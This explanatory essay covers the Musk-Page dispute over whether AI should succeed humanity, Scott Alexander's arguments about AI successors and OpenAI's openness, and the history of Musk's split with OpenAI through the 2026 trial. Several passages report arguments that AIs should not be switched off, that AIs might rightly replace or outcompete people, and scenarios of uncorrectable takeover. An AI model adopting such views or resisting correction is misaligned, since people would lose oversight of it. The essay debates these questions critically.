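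Metz and colleagues date the silence to soon after the party, but it can't have been complete that summer. They also describe a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX on August 14, 2015, which Isaacson says Page attended. Losing a prized scientist to a friend is a more common reason to stop speaking to him than disagreeing about the destiny of consciousness, and probably the likelier reason here. In 2016, Fortune still listed the pair among business leaders readers "didn't know were BFFs".

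### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

According to Tegmark, Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. He was more worried that fear of AI might delay this or lead to a military takeover of the technology.

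The word "speciesist" comes from animal ethics, where philosophers compared ignoring an animal's pain because of its species with ignoring a person's pain because of their race. Page extended the comparison to machines. If a being matters because of its mind, it's hard to see why it should matter what the mind is made of.

Musk has mostly accepted the label without answering the argument. "Yeah, I'm fully a specist," he told Fox News in April 2023, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. The interviewer on *God Coded* put Page's question to him again: unless people are made in God's image, why is their consciousness better than an advanced AI's? Musk replied that there was a good chance people are made in some creator's image, just as Tesla makes its humanoid robot, Optimus, in theirs. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026)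 quotes him as saying, "To Optimus, we are the gods." The comparison gives no reason to value a maker more than what it made.

Musk does think machines matter at least some, though. In October 2026 he wrote that cruelty to something that believes it is in pain "is not ok" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*). That is consistent with wanting humans to survive, because a person can object to hurting a mind without being willing to be replaced by it.

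Alexander had assumed that no argument could bridge the difference in values, but when he took up the question in January 2024, he found that he could imagine one future that would put him on Page's side and another that would put him on Musk's. He grouped Musk with the effective altruists, and Page with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Some of its adherents accept that AI may replace humans, and one of its websites declares "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

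In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs resemble the robots of science fiction, with hopes and dreams that people would recognise. Some humans merge with them. The machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or gradually die out, perhaps because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. The new civilisation remembers its ancestors fondly and has art, philosophy and political squabbles. In the pessimistic story, an AI that wants only paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, makes no art, and studies physics only to make more paperclips. Alexander expects an outcome between these two, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on the details.

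Alexander puts consciousness first among the details. If humanity's successors aren't conscious, replacing humanity might be a total loss. He doesn't know whether consciousness comes with any intelligence good enough to outcompete people or belongs to only a few kinds of mind. He and Page differ sharply on whether this matters. Over dinner before the quarrel, Page told Tegmark that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. Yet in Isaacson's version, Page's whole argument depends on consciousness being copied into a machine, because otherwise there would be nobody for a speciesist to be prejudiced against.

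Alexander would also be readier to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a GPT model can run at once, but he can't tell whether they would work together like a nation or like a hive mind. He also asks whether the machines would care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any goal requires some physics, but music may be an accidental by-product of the human brain, and hard training towards a single goal could remove it. This seems the weakest of his tests, because a lack of music would be a strange reason to wish that a conscious, happy civilisation of machines had never existed.

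He is most confident that humans and AIs won't merge by default. Surgeons could implant swords or guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. A brain chip that does arithmetic is hardly better than a handheld calculator, and a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that the person might no longer be the same. Any advantage from merging wouldn't last long, either. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

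Pacemakers are a partial counterexample to the point about tools, but they keep a body working and don't have to outthink a rival. The chess example is the better argument, and it counts against both Page and Musk. Page told the guests in Napa that humans would eventually merge with machines. Roytburg reports that Musk told the court his brain-chip company, Neuralink, aims at "AI-human symbiosis".

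### The alien fleet

Even if AI successors passed every test, Alexander would still feel some resistance to them replacing humanity. To explain why, he imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and are also conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. If humans found a trick to defeat the aliens, should they use it? Alexander bets that even Page would say yes. He thinks calling this speciesist would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property, and a species that does so isn't as superior as it thinks. He would be most willing to let AI replace humanity if it didn't do so by force.

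The example counters the view that being more advanced is enough to justify taking over. But the same rights would forbid humans to attack a peaceful alien planet, so it doesn't show that humans deserve special treatment. Alexander has found a reason to resist that doesn't depend on speciesism, but he hasn't really defended speciesism itself.

Suppose instead that the aliens come in peace. They settle on empty planets, trade honestly, and are such good company that people stop having children, until after a few centuries the last human dies of old age. Nobody has violated anyone's rights, so this is acceptable by Alexander's rule, and his optimistic story allows for something very like it. Musk would surely count it as a defeat. Alexander and Musk therefore clearly disagree about the peaceful aliens, just as, in the case of the warlike ones, Alexander clearly disagrees with the view that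 Musk ascribes to Page.

In a harder case between these two, AIs might legally outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live. Page's competition for resources could look like this, and Alexander doesn't settle in his post whether it would count as force.

As Tegmark remembers him, Page thought that digital minds would almost certainly turn out well if they were left free. He could therefore agree with Alexander about hostile aliens and still want to press ahead with AI, because he didn't expect AI to be hostile. On this account, the two men disagreed about how AI would turn out, and Musk was right to keep asking Page why he was so confident. Tegmark doesn't record a convincing answer.

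Others who accept AI successors have gone further. Reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him from a Wall Street Journal essay published that October. Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct. He thought it would be OK for people to go if they really were holding the universe back.

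Sutton is right that DNA isn't sacred. He compares AIs to children, and parents do hope their children will outlive them and make their own choices. But hardly any parent would accept being killed by a child, however gifted, and Alexander's rule requires only that our successors not kill us. Sutton also doesn't say who would decide that humanity was holding the universe back. If the AIs decided, the paperclip maximiser would judge itself justified in replacing us.

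A better reply is that AIs, unlike the aliens, learn from human writing, so they may pick up human ideas of fairness as well as human knowledge. Like most people with unusual values, even an AI with its own goals might find it easier to earn money, own property and ask for legal rights than to start a war. That would satisfy Alexander's condition. But this assumes that AIs would keep respecting other people's rights once they were strong enough to ignore them. Human writing also contains plenty of villains, and the "toxic persona" that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o probably came from there.

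AI also differs from the aliens in that their fleet already exists, while nobody has to build a superintelligence. This favours caution, because Page's complaint about enslaving digital minds applies only once such minds exist, and declining to create one wrongs nobody. Alexander concludes that successors he would trust with the future won't appear by default. Making them would take the same work as making AIs that people could trust to decide humanity's fate, and he wants that work done first.

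Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, calls the idea that people should step aside for AI "crazy" and says the few who hold it have great influence. Musk doesn't hold it, but his predictions have moved closer to Page's. In July 2026 he said that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, according to *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026). In October he conceded that Page might be right about self-replicating probes exploring the galaxy by 2100, according to *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (Fraga, 2026).

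Musk has also suggested that humanity may be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. When the interviewer on *God Coded* asked whether that would be a tragedy or a law of nature, Musk said that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. He still thought humans should remain as a backstop, because they are hardy, at least on Earth, and he said nobody knows how robust digital minds are. His preferred future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. But if digital minds proved robust, they would not need a backstop, and Musk's main remaining reason for keeping humans would be a preference for his own kind, which Page called a prejudice.

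## How did Musk help to found OpenAI, and why did he break with Altman?

After failing to stop Google from buying DeepMind, Musk helped to start a rival. Isaacson says Musk turned to Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. At a small dinner in Palo Alto, they decided to found a non-profit AI laboratory that would give away its software. They had concluded that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few run by big corporations, because they could keep one another in check. Musk wanted an AI counterpart to Linux, the free operating system that no company controls.

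Altman takes the first step in the founders' emails. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a note he sent Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman had concluded that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Isaacson writes that Musk looked for ways to counter Google after the only meeting of its AI safety council, which Musk thought worthless. But The New York Times dates that meeting to August, two months after Musk had accepted Altman's plan.

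In November, before OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that it would be a non-profit. Musk answered that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better, but he then let the matter drop and worked on recruitment and publicity. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had been thinking of a $100 million budget, which Musk said would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk told him to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

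OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015. Musk gave it far less than he had promised. Reporters at the trial put the amount at about $38 million. OpenAI (2024) said in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its reply to his first lawsuit, that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

### Should AI be open?

Alexander criticised the plan six days after the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on Slate Star Codex, his blog before Astral Codex Ten. The journalist Steven Levy had asked Musk and Altman whether sharing their work might empower a Dr. Evil, and Altman had answered that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander worried more that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence. Dr. Evil could use one for his own ends only if somebody had learned to control it, which Alexander did not expect.

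He was more afraid of a Dr. Amoral, who isn't malicious but wants to finish first and doesn't worry about safety. Dr. Good is willing to test his AI for years before he switches it on. Because testing takes time, Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers understand the danger and join him. But if he publishes his discoveries as he goes, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the tests and switch on his own AI first.

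The danger is greatest if AI improves suddenly, in a "hard takeoff". Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. On an imaginary intelligence scale where cows score 90 and modern humans 100, Alexander put chimpanzees at 99 and *Homo erectus* at 99.9. Computers might cross that last stretch just by simulating more neurons. Developers would then have little chance to correct an AI that had behaved well when it was as intelligent as a cow. Giving everyone their own AI wouldn't help, because soon nobody would control any of them.

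Alexander also thought the founders exaggerated the danger of a monopoly. People once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments can also break up a company that gets too strong. Even if Google secretly built an AI more powerful than the government, Alexander would rather have Larry Page rule the world than see the human race destroyed. Musk probably wouldn't have accepted that choice, because he believed Page didn't care whether humanity survived.

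AI has so far improved more gradually than in Alexander's worst case. OpenAI took almost six years to get from a program that won one-on-one matches of the video game Dota, in 2017, to GPT-4, in 2023. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's approach made most sense if progress was slow, and by 2023 he too hoped for a world in which many people have AIs. But Dr. Amoral would be dangerous even in a slow transition if an AI eventually became too strong to correct, because he would reach that point without having done the tests.

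On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published email sent Musk a link to the post and warned that his approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist he had helped recruit from Google. Within an hour Sutskever had summarized Alexander's argument accurately and conceded much of it. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it attracted recruits. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

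Alexander's post prompted this admission but probably didn't change the policy. Altman had written in June 2015 that the founders would keep discussing what to share. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Alexander had ended his post by hoping that OpenAI had a process like this. OpenAI had planned one, but Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

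### Four seats out of seven

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders realised that they needed far more computing power than they could expect donors to pay for. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk was ready to change OpenAI's non-profit structure. After a July meeting, Brockman reported that Musk had said a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any more. When OpenAI's Dota program beat the world's best players in August, Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

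The founders then spent six weeks arguing about who would be in charge. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI published this while Musk was suing it, but messages from the time support most of it. Brockman and Shivon Zilis, a go-between, discussed how Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. Musk also had his wealth manager register a company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, to become the new OpenAI. There is weaker evidence that he wanted the shares to help raise $80 billion for a city on Mars, since that claim relies on OpenAI's memory of a phone call.

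Musk set out his terms for the board on September 13. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve members and probably sixteen. His share of the votes would fall as it grew:

$$\frac{4}{7}\approx 57\%,\qquad \frac{4}{12}\approx 33\%,\qquad \frac{4}{16}=25\%$$

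But nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block a new member, and Musk would have appointed four. He may well have meant to give up control, but he could have kept it as long as his appointees stayed loyal.

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", admitting that they had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of losing Musk. They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiations that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They had started OpenAI to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", they argued, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he so wanted to be chief executive, and asked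 him whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could either go and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and he would stop funding it until they had firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". This reply is the best support in the emails for his later complaint that the others used a charity to build a business, although a week earlier he had been negotiating for control of that business himself.

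### The capped-profit company

OpenAI remained a non-profit for the moment and looked for other ways to raise money. It considered selling a cryptocurrency, but Musk refused to support this. On January 31, 2018, he told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without dramatic action. The next day he forwarded a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use the money from Tesla's cars to fund its work. Musk thought only this plan had any chance of success, and that the chance was small. OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board on February 20.

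Isaacson attributes the break to the failed merger and to Musk's determination to develop AI at his own companies. That explanation fits Musk's last weeks at OpenAI, but it leaves out the dispute over control five months earlier. Isaacson also says Altman started a for-profit arm after Musk left, without mentioning that Musk had already agreed to one.

Musk learned of the new plan early, in March 2018, when Zilis told him that Altman was designing an investment with a limit on returns. In April Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and Musk said it sounded fine. That December Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at "0%. Not 1%". He wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should give up.

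In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board stayed in control. Altman had sent Musk the announcement in advance, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

Musk objected in October 2022, after seeing that OpenAI was worth $20 billion. He texted Altman that he had provided almost all of its early funding and that this was "a bait and switch". Altman admitted that it felt bad, said he had seen no other way to raise enough money, and offered him shares. Isaacson reports that in February 2023 Musk summoned Altman to Twitter's offices and told him to bring the founding documents. Altman offered shares again and Musk declined them, so it's hard to believe that he only wanted a cut of the money. But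 he formed xAI on March 9, and thirteen days later he signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI complains that only it had a system at that level, so only it would have had to stop.

### Alexander on the price of a charity

Musk first sued on February 29, 2024, as Rachel Metz (2024) reported, alleging that OpenAI's close ties to Microsoft had undermined its mission of creating open-source technology. Within a week OpenAI published Sutskever's email about becoming less open and Musk's reply, "Yup". This weakened Musk's complaint about openness but not his charge of private gain, since Sutskever had written in the same email that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI. Musk filed a second suit in federal court on August 5, 2024.

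By early 2025 OpenAI wanted to free its business from the non-profit's control. Alexander examined the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, with help from someone who had looked into it closely but wasn't an insider. He wrote that Musk claimed to have objected to the focus on profit, while Altman claimed that Musk had agreed to it but wanted to be in charge. Alexander didn't choose between these accounts, although OpenAI had published many of the 2017 messages the previous December. Those messages support Altman's claim that Musk had agreed to a for-profit.

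Most of the post is about money. A non-profit cannot legally sell its assets for less than they are worth, and OpenAI's value depended on who controlled it. Alexander supposes that OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the non-profit and would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company with no assets could then buy OpenAI by giving the non-profit 40% of its shares. After the sale those shares would be worth $40 billion, $10 billion more than the non-profit gave up, and the new company's owners would hold $60 billion of stock for which they paid nothing. The non-profit would get only a seventh of the $70 billion that the sale creates.

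Musk offered $97.4 billion, more than twice the $40 billion that Altman had floated. Alexander passed on a rumour that the bid was a ploy to make Altman's supporters on the board turn it down and then have to explain to regulators why they had accepted less from Altman. Alexander thought they had a decent excuse, because they could argue that keeping Musk away from "the control panel for the machine god" was worth $57 billion to humanity. Sutskever and Brockman had raised the same concern about Musk in 2017.

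Alexander also doubted that any price would be enough. The non-profit existed to create AI that benefits humanity, and he suspected it could do that better by owning OpenAI than by giving away billions of dollars. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The non-profit owned about a quarter of it at the time of the trial.

### A verdict about the calendar

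The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning they had taken gifts for a charitable purpose and used them for something else. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, or keeping gains they had no right to, and accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

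Molo's best evidence came from Brockman. In a journal from OpenAI's early days, Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Brockman also told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The lawyers spent hours on the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, which they used to question his honesty.

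Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, tried to move it into Tesla and then abandoned it. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor. Musk himself testified that he left partly because his co-founders wouldn't give him a fair share of the equity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he objected to profit as such. But even if Musk wanted OpenAI for himself, he could still be right in accusing Altman and Brockman of misusing a charity.

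The jury never got that far. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he sued on August 5, 2024, so his claim was too late if it arose before August 5, 2021. OpenAI argued that it arose well before then, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the cap on profits. This is a reasonable distinction, since under the cap most of a very large fortune would still have gone to the charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case over timing and left the question to the jury. But Musk had read the plan for the subsidiary in 2019, and he was already calling OpenAI a bait and switch in October 2022, before Microsoft's investment.

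On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late on both claims. They found for Microsoft on the same ground. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors decided only the question of timing, so OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, went too far when he said they had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". No court has decided whether Altman and Brockman broke a charitable trust.

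The verdict interrupted a hearing on what Musk might receive if he won. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had spent an hour testifying that $134 billion of OpenAI's value came from Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put the suit at $150 billion, but the $134 billion figure is better because it comes from testimony. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to be removed from the board.

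Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). He said that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that the only question was when. He also said the precedent would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Four months later, according to Axios, he and Altman backed a call from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development.
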